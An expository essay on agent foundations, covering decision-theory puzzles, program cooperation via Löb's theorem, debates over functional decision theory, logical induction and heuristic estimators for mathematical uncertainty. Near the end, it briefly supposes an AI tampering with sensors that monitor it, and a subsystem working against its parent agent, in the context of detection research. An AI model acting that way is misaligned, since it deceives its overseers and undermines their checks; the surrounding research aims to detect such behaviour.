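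Nearly every mathematician thinks the axioms are consistent, so action 1 would presumably pay $10. But there is a short, valid proof that action 1 leads to $0, which looks like the wrong answer. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then it has found a proof that action 1 pays $10. Anyone can check that proof, so the axioms also prove that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that it gets $10 and that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the axioms must then be inconsistent, so the payoff is $0. The chicken rule would not help, because the axioms cannot prove that the agent avoids action 1.

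Agents that learn from experience have a similar problem, since they never learn the payoff of an action they always avoid. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers the obvious remedy of occasionally trying every action at random. An agent that sometimes takes the $10 by chance will notice that it gets $10. Newcomb's problem is harder. When a commenter suggested adding randomness in 2012, cousin_it asked whether the agent and the predictor's copy of it would share the same random source. If they do, whoever set up the problem has in effect told the agent where its copy is. If they don't, the predictor can't foresee the random choices, so an agent that normally takes one box gets $1,001,000 on the rare occasions when it takes both, and it learns to take both.

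So far, formalization had done what its defenders promise. It showed that a reasonable-looking design fails, and each repair was precise enough for someone to find where it stops working. The error in the definition was easy to see because the right answer was obvious in advance.

### Two programs that cooperate

The branch's best positive result also relies on Löb's theorem. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because they will reason alike and so do the same thing. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". The idea is attractive, but it is hard to tell how similar the players have to be, and most decision theorists did not accept that similarity was enough to justify cooperating.

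In the 1980s, economists found an exact version of the idea that similar agents can cooperate. Two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma after seeing each other's source code, and each cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. Identical programs do cooperate, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of them makes both defect, even though the program still does the same thing. Identical code is a much narrower condition than similarity. Having each program simulate its opponent is no better, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever.

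Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

When FairBot plays another FairBot, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look possible, since each program seems to be waiting for the other. Let *X* be the statement that the first one cooperates and *Y* the statement that the second one does. Reading the code is enough to prove

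□*Y* → *X* and □*X* → *Y*.

If "*X* and *Y*" is provable, then *X* and *Y* are each provable, so both are true. That is,

□(*X* and *Y*) → (*X* and *Y*),

and by Löb's theorem "*X* and *Y*" is provable. Both programs find proofs, and both cooperate. Slepnev was the first to prove this, in an unpublished draft.

Few people would have guessed this result, and intuition is also a poor guide to similar cases. For example, a program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that its opponent will defect sounds more trusting than FairBot, but two such programs defect against each other. The same argument proves this, with *X* and *Y* now standing for defection.

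Two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different systems of logic. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets $2 when it could have had $3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator and gets the $3. It has to search for the second proof in a stronger system, which adds an axiom that the first system is consistent. Without that axiom, it could not prove that a proof-searching opponent will fail to find a false proof that the defector cooperates.

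Two of the paper's coauthors wrote a computer program that checked the results, a kind of independent check that is rare in this field. The 2016 paper proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reuses the FairBot derivation in work on groups of AI agents. Others can build on the theorem because everything in it is defined.

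The theorem does not vindicate superrationality in general, because Rapoport was writing about people, who can't read each other's source code or prove theorems about it. It also leaves open which program one ought to submit. Barasz and colleagues tried to define the best program and found obstacles to each natural definition. FairBot follows a rule its programmer chose and never computes what would happen if it defected, but a theory that tells an agent how to choose has to address that question.

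### A formula with an unknown input

Functional decision theory, or FDT, is the best-known attempt to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares start from a standard formula for causal decision theory, in which an agent with observations *x* takes the action *a* that maximizes

E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*).

Here *V* is the value of the outcome and E is its expected value. The agent has a graph whose arrows show what causes what. The operation "do" sets the action to *a*, recalculates everything the action affects, and leaves the rest unchanged. In Newcomb's problem no arrow runs from the action to the prediction, so the contents of box B are the same whichever action is set.

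FDT replaces the physical action with the output of the agent's own decision procedure:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the action *a* that maximizes E(*V* | **do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)**).

*P* contains the agent's probabilities, and *G* is a graph that covers mathematical as well as causal dependence. The part in bold needs a logical counterfactual. FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is a fixed mathematical function with one correct output, so to evaluate any other action, the agent must suppose a mathematical falsehood like 6288 + 1048 = 7337.

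Yudkowsky and Soares first write the formula for functional decision theory (FDT) with an operator called "true", which would adjust the agent's beliefs to a world where a given mathematical statement holds. They admit that nobody knows how to define this operator. They then assume they are given a graph, *G*, that shows what else would change if the procedure's output did, which leaves open how to construct the graph. Judea Pearl had explained how to learn a causal graph from observations and experiments, but no one had done this for mathematical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

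For Newcomb's problem, they draw an arrow from the procedure to the prediction. The formula then gives an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Without that arrow, the formula would give a higher value to taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does. The formula is exact and the calculation is correct, but they drew the arrow because they already held the informal view that the prediction depends on the procedure.

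They considered avoiding the problem by having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different procedure. That supposition is possible, but the predictor has studied the procedure the agent actually uses. To get the right answer, the agent has to imagine that the predictor reacts as if this procedure had a different output, which is again a logical counterfactual.

### Objections to the missing definition

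Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). One of his complaints was that we have no good model of what it means to suppose something impossible.

Mathematicians make such suppositions when they prove something by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose there is one and draw conclusions until they reach a contradiction. If an FDT agent reasoned like this, anything would follow from the false supposition that it takes both boxes. It could conclude that Box B is empty and also that the box contains a million dollars, which is the five-and-ten problem again. To avoid this, the agent has to stop drawing some valid conclusions, and the theory doesn't specify which. Its beliefs would then violate the rules of probability, but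 Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem that assumes beliefs obey those rules.

Schwarz also asked how much else changes when an agent imagines its decision procedure choosing differently. Suppose the procedure would in fact take both boxes here and refuse to pay a blackmailer elsewhere. When the agent imagines the procedure taking one box, can it assume that the procedure would still refuse to pay the blackmailer? If not, the agent might choose an act here because of its effects on a different problem.

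The philosopher William MacAskill made related objections in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows only the agent's nationality, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She isn't running anyone's algorithm, so FDT apparently has the agent take both boxes, though the case for taking one seems just as good as in the original problem. MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It might be computing the negative of each answer, or its makers might use the minus sign to mean "positive". He wrote that without an account of such cases, FDT is more a "promissory note" than a new theory.

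Yudkowsky and Soares had answered part of this in advance. They called the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, and pointed out that mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either it or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs to answer only narrow questions about how others would predict it, which people do fairly well. But the mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false, and the difficulty arises when an agent has worked out its own choice and so knows which suppositions about that choice are false. People's ability to answer the narrow questions suggests that a good account may exist, but doesn't show what it is.

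Abram Demski gave two other answers in a comment on MacAskill's critique. First, he understood FDT as an umbrella term for a family of theories, so some of the vagueness was deliberate. Second, he argued that other theories face the same problem once the agent is a program that can prove things about its own actions. He is right about the second point, since evidential decision theory requires dividing zero by zero when the agent is certain what it will do. But showing that other theories share the problem does not supply the missing definition.

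### Objections to the verdicts

Other objections would remain even if someone defined logical counterfactuals. In an example from Schwarz, a blackmailer will ruin someone unless they make a single payment of $1. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they can predict a refusal. Schwarz finds this insane, since the blackmail has already happened. He adds that neither side can prove its judgment right from neutral premises.

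MacAskill's example is more extreme. Someone must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn them to death if they take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated them and put the bomb in the left box if she predicted that they would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted they would take the right box. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death.

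Demski defended this choice with an older relative of FDT, updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent picks a policy, meaning a rule for what to do after each thing it might see, and judges it by the probabilities it had before it saw anything. An agent whose policy is to go right always pays $100, while one whose policy is to go left pays nothing and burns to death only if the predictor errs, which has probability 10<sup>−24</sup>. Going left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 ÷ 10<sup>−24</sup>, or 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. Demski thinks it is fair to count outcomes with no bomb, because whoever describes the problem should also explain how people come to be in it.

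This calculation uses no logical counterfactual, because the story gives the error rate. The exact criterion also let the two sides clear up a misunderstanding. MacAskill had objected that someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since learned that they prefer hummus, would have to choose avocado because their earlier probabilities favored it. Demski answered that the best policy by those same probabilities is to eat whichever one you turn out to like.

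Another commenter noted that MacAskill did not specify whether the simulated person in the bomb story saw a bomb. If the simulation showed an empty left box, then a good policy is to go left when that box is empty and right when it holds a bomb. Anyone who sees the bomb then knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and UDT recommends going right, as MacAskill does. UDT's advice therefore depends on the missing detail, though MacAskill had presented that advice as clear and absurd.

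Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) have their own example, in which a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in exchange for a promise to pay $1,000 in town. The driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether the promise is sincere. Once in town, a follower of causal or evidential decision theory sees no reason to pay. Someone who knows they won't pay can't promise sincerely, so the driver almost certainly leaves them to die. An FDT agent would pay, so it can promise sincerely and almost certainly gets the lift. Yudkowsky and Soares note that many people approve of paying the driver but would take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, although the two problems have the same structure.

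MacAskill and Schwarz can accept much of this. MacAskill thinks being the sort of person who cooperates can be rational even when the act of cooperating isn't, and Schwarz would build an agent that follows causal decision theory but cares about others and has some pride. The argument about verdicts is therefore partly about whether a decision theory should be used to judge acts or to design agents, and defining logical counterfactuals would not settle that.

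People often mix the two kinds of objection. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay from June 2026, argues both that FDT is too underspecified to make any real recommendations and that the recommendations it supposedly makes are "extremely implausible". Each complaint is reasonable, but they weaken each other, because critics can't hold an absurd consequence against FDT in a case where it has no definite consequences. The essay also insists that decision theories are about rational choices, not useful dispositions. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that this was a way to "define your way to victory".

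Defenders sometimes have the same trouble. One commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* asserts that a trivial calculation shows what winning agents do in all of Schwarz's cases, but admits not knowing whether FDT agrees.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (July 2026) tries to make the verdicts easier to accept, without changing them, by treating them as cooperation with one's past self. This may well help with the desert and bomb cases, where it is natural to say that the agent is keeping to an earlier plan. It seems to help less with a distant copy, because one still has to explain why the copy would have planned differently if the agent had.

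### What an earlier demand would have done

Some researchers who worked on these theories have become less confident in them. MIRI (2019) reported that around December 2018 Demski had turned against the "classical decision-theory" approach, which treats learning and deciding as separate problems. In 2023 Dai listed seven unsolved problems for UDT, including how to define logical counterfactuals, and was no longer sure the theory was on the right track. He thought UDT had mainly shown that decision theory is more puzzling than people had realized.

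In one of Dai's puzzles, 99% of people follow UDT and 1% follow causal decision theory. Nobody can tell who is who, and random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma. If the UDT agents cooperate, they get 0.99 × $2 = $1.98 on average, while the others defect and get 0.99 × $3 + 0.01 × $1 = $2.98. This is awkward for anyone who recommends UDT on the grounds that its followers do better. Vanessa Kosoy replied that her theory was close to resolving most of the problems on the list. When she wrote out the details for this one, she found that some of her earlier claims were wrong.

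Insisting on a definition early helped in 2012, when people asked for a formal version of a vague worry and the resulting example changed how they designed agents. It is less clear that it would have helped with superrationality. If critics in the 1960s had refused to discuss the idea without a definition of "similar", its supporters might have settled for identical players, which is exact but much too narrow. Löb's theorem had been available since 1955, but it took about half a century for someone to see that it applied.

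Nobody has yet produced an accepted definition of logical counterfactuals, but referees did not require one before accepting work on FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defended FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the leading journals in the field, although its version also relies on an unexplained notion of dependence. Requiring a definition would have stopped the work, which would have been a real loss, because the attempts to define counterfactuals by proofs and by proof lengths failed in informative ways.

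A more modest demand would have taken little work to meet. Yudkowsky and Soares could have separated the cases where the problem states how the prediction depends on the agent's policy, which UDT already handled exactly, from those where the agent has to work this out. Demski explained that they concentrated on the second kind because it was harder. But they also claimed that FDT agents get more utility than their rivals, and readers could not tell how much of that claim depended on arrows they had drawn by hand.

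FDT's proponents could also have specified what the graph should look like for particular opponents. FairBot settles one such case because it cooperates with a copy of itself written in another programming language. But if an opponent merely matches the agent's choice 98% of the time, FDT has no rule for deciding whether to draw an arrow linking their choices.

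## Logical uncertainty: from informal requirements to a formal criterion

Researchers have made more progress on logical uncertainty than on logical counterfactuals. They started from an equally vague question, but since 2016 they have had an exact criterion and a proof that a computer program can meet it.

Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of π would probably say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7, because there are ten digits and no reason to favor any of them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *Logical Induction* (2016) that standard probability theory does not allow this answer. It requires that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. In logic, every statement implies any true statement. So if the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the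 digit isn't a 7, the probability must be 0.

The usual defense of these laws is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But here the bookmaker only needs to have calculated the digit to do this, so by that standard nobody is rational unless they already know all of mathematics.

I. J. Good had noticed the difficulty by 1950. An obvious fix is to let people ignore an implication until somebody proves it, but this does not determine what probability they should assign in the meantime.

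### What a solution should do

Nobody knew what a full solution would look like, so researchers collected properties that it ought to have. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 of them, several from the 1950s and 1960s. In everyday language, the main ones are these:

- A computer program can calculate the probabilities, or at least approximate them better and better.
- Given unlimited time, the probabilities would obey all the ordinary laws.
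- Before then, they respect relationships that the reasoner has noticed. If a program cannot print both 0 and 1, the probabilities of the two outputs add up to at most 1, even if nobody has run it.
- If the reasoner knows nothing better, it goes by frequencies, as with the 10% for a digit of π.
- It never becomes certain of a claim that nobody can prove, or certain that a claim is false if nobody can refute it.
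- As it checks more and more cases of a claim about all numbers, and the claim always holds, its confidence in the claim approaches certainty.
- It expects its later opinions to be more accurate than its present ones.
- Nobody can, in practice, make unlimited money by betting against it.

Early formal proposals met only some of these requirements. The simplest is a program that gives every statement a probability of 0 and raises it to 1 when a proof is found. It is eventually right about every theorem, but useless beforehand. In 2012 Abram Demski described a program whose probabilities obey the ordinary laws in the limit, but with no guarantee that they are sensible earlier. Marcus Hutter and others proposed a more attractive set of probabilities in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski proved that no program can approximate it.

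The requirements also conflicted. No method can be computable, obey the laws of probability in the limit, and become certain of every general claim whose cases all hold. Each of the three sounds reasonable, and people had been asking for the last one since 1964. Researchers could prove that it had to be dropped only after all three had been stated exactly.

### Misleading someone with true theorems

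The standard way to respond to evidence is Bayesian updating, which means ruling out the possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that this can fail badly when applied to mathematics in the natural way, by giving every statement a starting probability and updating on each theorem once it is proved. Someone who chooses which proofs to present can push the reasoner's confidence in a claim as low as they like, then as high as they like, and so on forever, without presenting anything false.

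The simplest version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, applies to any reasoner whose probabilities are computable, consistent with the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and never 0 for a theorem. Let *x* be a claim with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

1. There is a theorem *t* that the reasoner considers at most 50% likely if *x* is true. Otherwise it would give every theorem more than 50%, and so every refutable statement less than 50%. A program could then separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, which logicians have proved impossible.
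2. The troll proves "if *x*, then *t*". This is true because *t* is a theorem.
3. The reasoner rules out the possibilities in which *x* is true and *t* is false. Those made up at least half the probability of *x*. The possibilities in which *x* is false all remain, so the odds of *x* fall by at least half.

If a reasoner starts at even odds and the odds halve with each such theorem, they are 1 to 1,024 after ten. To raise the odds again, the troll uses the same trick against "not *x*". The cycle can go on forever only if *x* is never proved or refuted, but the troll can also badly mislead the reasoner about claims that are eventually settled. Something milder may happen to real mathematicians. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, and Demski suggests that learning this may lower a person's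 confidence in the axiom.

Demski had hoped to avoid such problems by having the reasoner update on the fact that *t* is provable instead of on *t* itself, but he proved that this version is vulnerable too. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches an argument that the troll does not need especially powerful theorems. Demski worried less about malicious strangers than about mathematicians misleading themselves by looking at proofs in an unlucky order.

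Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the mistake was to ignore where the information came from. If a friend hands you ten red balls from a ball pit, you learn much less about the colors in the pit when you know the friend was looking for red ones.

Sam Eisenstat later found a construction that takes the source into account, and Demski wrote it up in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It reuses a version of Demski's 2012 method, which draws a random sequence of statements, discarding any that contradict earlier ones. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ever appears in the sequence. Eisenstat treated the sequence as the order in which theorems are announced. For example, when the seventh theorem arrives, the reasoner updates on "the seventh announcement is *t*" rather than only on *t*.

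This defeats the troll because an undecided claim could always be the next announcement. If each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking *x* and the same chance of picking "not *x*", then no series of proofs can take the probability of *x* below 0.1% or above 99.9% until it is decided. A troll could still move the probability widely within those limits, but Eisenstat also proved that the probabilities converge, and that the values they converge to depend only on which theorems eventually arrive, not on their order.

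Eisenstat's construction shows that a Bayesian reasoner can resist a troll's manipulation, but not that the reasoner will be good at spotting patterns. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* still considered logical induction the "gold standard" for logical uncertainty. Logical induction's probabilities do not exactly follow Bayesian updating, but trolls can't manipulate them forever either.

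### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a stock market in which every mathematical statement is a stock. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. Each day, the market sets new prices and a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. For example, the list for day *n* might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

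A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its trades must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Some statements will never be proved or refuted, so we need another way to value a trader's shares. Call an assignment of "true" and "false" to all statements a plausible world on day *n* if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on that day's list true. A trader's net worth after day *n* in a plausible world *W* is

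*V*<sub>*n*</sub>(*W*) = cash + number of shares held in statements that are true in *W*,

where the cash is negative if the trader has spent more than it received, and shares it has sold without owning them count as negative.

The trader exploits the market if *V*<sub>*n*</sub>(*W*) is bounded below but not above over all days *n* and all worlds *W* plausible on day *n*. The logical induction criterion is that **no efficient trader exploits the market**. A market that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

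Suppose the market always sells "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader exploits the market, because it is never more than $5 down and gains 50 cents every day from then on.

Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose someone has proved that at least one of two statements is true, but neither can be proved on its own. A trader who pays 20 cents for a share in one and 30 cents for a share in the other spends 50 cents on shares worth at least $1 in every plausible world.

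This criterion weakens the Dutch book argument in two ways. It considers only efficient trading strategies, and a trader violates it only if the trader can win without limit. A trader that happens to have the 87,653rd digit of π written into its code can win some money before the theorem prover reaches that digit, but only a finite amount.

### Why such a market can exist

There are infinitely many efficient traders and they react to the prices, so it is not obvious that any prices could prevent all of them from exploiting the market. The proof constructs suitable prices in three steps.

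1. **Beat a single trader.** Take any prices, raise the price of whatever the trader would buy at those prices, and lower the price of whatever it would sell, without going above $1 or below $0. Because the trades vary continuously, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain in any world. A program can search for prices so close to these that the trader gains at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*. That adds up to less than $1 however long the market runs.
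2. **Limit each trader's losses.** Give a trader a budget of *b* dollars and scale down any trade that could lose more than it has left. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so with a large enough budget it can carry on as before.
3. **Combine all the traders into one firm.** List the efficient traders and let the firm make all their trades at once, with those of trader number *k* on budget *b* scaled down by a factor of 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>. Together, the members can never lose more than $2. If any of them could win without limit, the firm could too.

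The market then uses the first step to set each day's prices, treating the firm as its only trader. The firm never wins more than $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

The proof depends on the requirement of continuity. Consider the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, a share is worth $1 and traders should buy. Otherwise it is worthless and they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly at 50 cents would buy or sell at every price. If its trades vary continuously, there must be a price between buying and selling at which it does nothing. In a logical inductor, the prices of a series of such statements, one for each day, approach 50 cents and get so close that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on.

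### What follows from the criterion

Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could exploit them. For example, suppose a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was low and sell it whenever the price was high, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than one share. So every price must settle down. This holds in whatever order the theorem prover presents its results, so a troll can't keep the prices moving forever.

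Logical inductors can also predict theorems before they are proved. For example, a slow program might print 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although nobody can prove this in general. Running the program proves it for any particular input, but that may take centuries. The price on day *n* of "for input *n*, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1, because otherwise a trader could keep buying these statements for less and profit once they are proved. The prices of the three possible outputs also come to add up to about $1, even before anyone knows which is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

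The digits of π are a similar case. Some series of digits, such as those at positions given by Ackermann's fast-growing function, are so far out that no efficient method can predict them. The price on day *n* of "the *n*th digit in this series is a 7" approaches 10 cents, provided that no efficient strategy can pick out a part of the series where 7s are more or less common than one in ten.

A statement that nobody can prove or refute keeps a price strictly between $0 and $1. If its price approached zero, a trader with $1 could buy one share for 50 cents or less, another for 25 cents or less, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 but could collect any number of shares, each of which might be worth $1.

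A logical inductor also comes to trust its future prices, roughly speaking. If we ask for the probability of a claim on the assumption that its price will later be above 95 cents, the answer is at least about 95%. (It makes an exception for paradoxical statements like the one about 50 cents.)

Logical inductors meet 12 of the 17 requirements. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote only two of these into the definition, which requires that a program can calculate the prices and that nobody can exploit them in practice. The other ten follow from the definition. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning about mathematics is. The evidence would be much weaker if they had written all twelve into the definition.

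### Only in the long run

All of these guarantees concern what happens eventually. If we set every price in a logical inductor to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because nobody can make an unlimited profit from a finite number of mistakes. For the same reason, the criterion allows any price for a claim about the 87,653rd digit of π until the theorem prover settles that digit. The theorem doesn't answer the original question, which was about a single digit, because it covers only infinite series of digits.

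Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can work out, in general, how long one has to wait for sensible prices. Such a program would let us decide whether any given statement is provable, which is impossible. Their construction searches for prices by brute force, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Nobody can direct it toward a question that matters, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and it does not solve the problem of logical counterfactuals.

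The first of these limits matters most for agent foundations, because an embedded agent has deadlines and a reasoner could satisfy the criterion while giving absurd answers for the next billion years. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can carry out that theory, but many practical methods share its basic idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalizing complexity. The ideas behind logical induction might also turn out to be useful in practice, but the theorems would not guarantee that methods based on them worked.

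### Guessing like a number theorist

Number theorists came to believe that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2, because of an argument that is not a proof. A random number up to *N* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *N*. If we treat "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" as independent, both are true with a probability of about

1/ln *N* × 1/ln *N* = 1/(ln *N*)².

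For numbers near 10,000 this is about 1 in 85, so we should expect roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are actually four, which is a little lucky. The expected number of pairs up to *N* grows without limit as *N* does, so there should be infinitely many.

A logical inductor would not change its price for the twin prime conjecture on noticing this argument. It would learn to trust such arguments only after they had predicted well in other cases. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, want a program that can recognize a good argument of this kind. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. They call the key step the presumption of independence. If we know nothing about how two quantities are related, we estimate the average of their product by multiplying their averages. Terence Tao had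 described essentially the same rule in 2012.

But this presumption can fail completely. The same reasoning implies that *x* and *x* + 1 are both prime for infinitely many *x*, when this is true only for *x* = 2, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%, but without a proof nobody can rule out a further correction that would overturn it.

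Christiano and colleagues are looking for a program they call a heuristic estimator, which takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties that it should have. Its estimate of a known constant is that constant, and its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates of the terms. It accepts ordinary proofs. Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimates, and neither does reordering or repeating arguments. Finally, it presumes independence when there is no reason not to. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

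One of their examples shows how a simple rule fails. Suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint of a quantity's proven range. Let *A* and *B* each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The estimate for *AB* is 1/2, although 1/4 would be more sensible. The estimates for *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) are also 1/2. The four estimates therefore add up to 2, even though the products always add up to 1.

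Christiano and colleagues also considered a seventh property, that a valid argument should never make an estimate worse. They rejected it because of a counterexample. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum at 0. A proof that *A* = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if *B* and *C* are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the new estimate is further off than the old one.

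The chance that a logic circuit outputs 1 is hard to estimate, even when the circuit is small. In one example with three random input bits, treating every gate as independent gives an estimate of 30/64. The true chance is 1/4, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input. ARC's best attempt at a general method takes advice about which correlations to track, but it often produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

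*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's thesis, explores some of the requirements for circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

ARC is interested in heuristic arguments because some AI systems are too complicated for formal proof. *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates the idea with a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Suppose two sensors each fire 0.1% of the time. If they were independent, the first would fire and the second would fire exactly 100 steps later 0.0001% of the time, but this happens 0.01% of the time. An argument that treats all cells as independent cannot explain the difference. Adding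 that gliders sometimes form by chance and take 100 steps to travel from the first sensor to the second raises the estimate to about 0.004%. Researchers could then check whether a glider caused a particular pair of signals or something else did, such as an AI tampering with the sensors. ARC says it is unsure whether this will work for general heuristic arguments.

### Requirements and failed attempts

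The informal requirements made logical induction possible in two ways. First, Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 had called for a weaker version of the bookmaker argument, and the logical induction criterion is that version, with "in practice" replaced by a definition from the theory of computation. Second, the list of requirements was the standard for judging the new definition, and without it the ten properties that followed would have been miscellaneous theorems.

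But some of the requirements were wrong, or at least impossible to combine, and people discovered this by trying to make them exact, as with certainty about general claims and ARC's seventh property. Failed attempts also produced ideas that were useful later. Eisenstat's solution uses Demski's old method with a new interpretation, and Demski's theorem about trolls had shown what needed to change. Insisting on a finished definition in 1967 would have achieved little, since even the idea of an efficient computation was only beginning to develop.

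Decision theorists also had informal requirements and instructive failures, but they still have no accepted definition of a logical counterfactual. One difference is that somebody can eventually calculate a digit of π and check the forecasts. The traders in the proof depend on this, because their bets pay out when theorems are proved. Nobody can similarly check a claim about what would have happened if a program had taken the $10. ARC's problem is closer to forecasting digits of π, because Christiano and colleagues planned to collect many convincing heuristic arguments and keep some of them private to test a proposed estimator on cases its designers had never seen.

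## Embedded agency: informal problem statements and a failed proof

Logical uncertainty is only part of what makes an embedded agent hard to describe. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant sort the difficulties into four problems and explain most of them with stories and drawings rather than definitions.

### Four problems

The problem of decision theory is how an agent can compare its actions when it is part of the world those actions affect, as in the choice between $5 and $10. The problem of embedded world-models is how an agent can represent a world bigger than itself. This includes logical uncertainty and self-reference. For example, no map of an unfinished road can be right if the builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else. Players of rock-paper-scissors avoid a similar problem by choosing at random, playing each move a third of the time. In 2015 Benja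 Fallenstein and two colleagues extended this idea to agents that reason about each other, but these agents need unlimited computing power.

Robust delegation is the problem of handing a goal to a successor that is more capable than oneself. Demski and Garrabrant compare the successor's side of this problem to helping a toddler whose wishes don't make sense. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against it. For example, an agent that builds houses might create a part to handle the stairs, and that part might care about stairs even when they don't help the house.

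Working without definitions let Demski and Garrabrant see connections between these problems. An embedded agent's future self is another part of the world, so building a trustworthy successor and keeping its own goals while learning are much the same task for the agent. They also noticed that Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people try to maximize it, applies to both an agent's successors and its parts.

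Some of the survey's fragments are exact. Suppose an agent scores its options imperfectly, but we have a trusted method of picking options at random. Under that method, the score overestimates an option's value by at most *c* on average. If the agent instead picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *f* of those options, the average overestimate is at most *c*/*f*, because in the worst case all the overestimation is in that fraction. If *c* is $1 and *f* is 1%, the limit is $100. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the formula doesn't help with finding the trusted method or estimating *c*.

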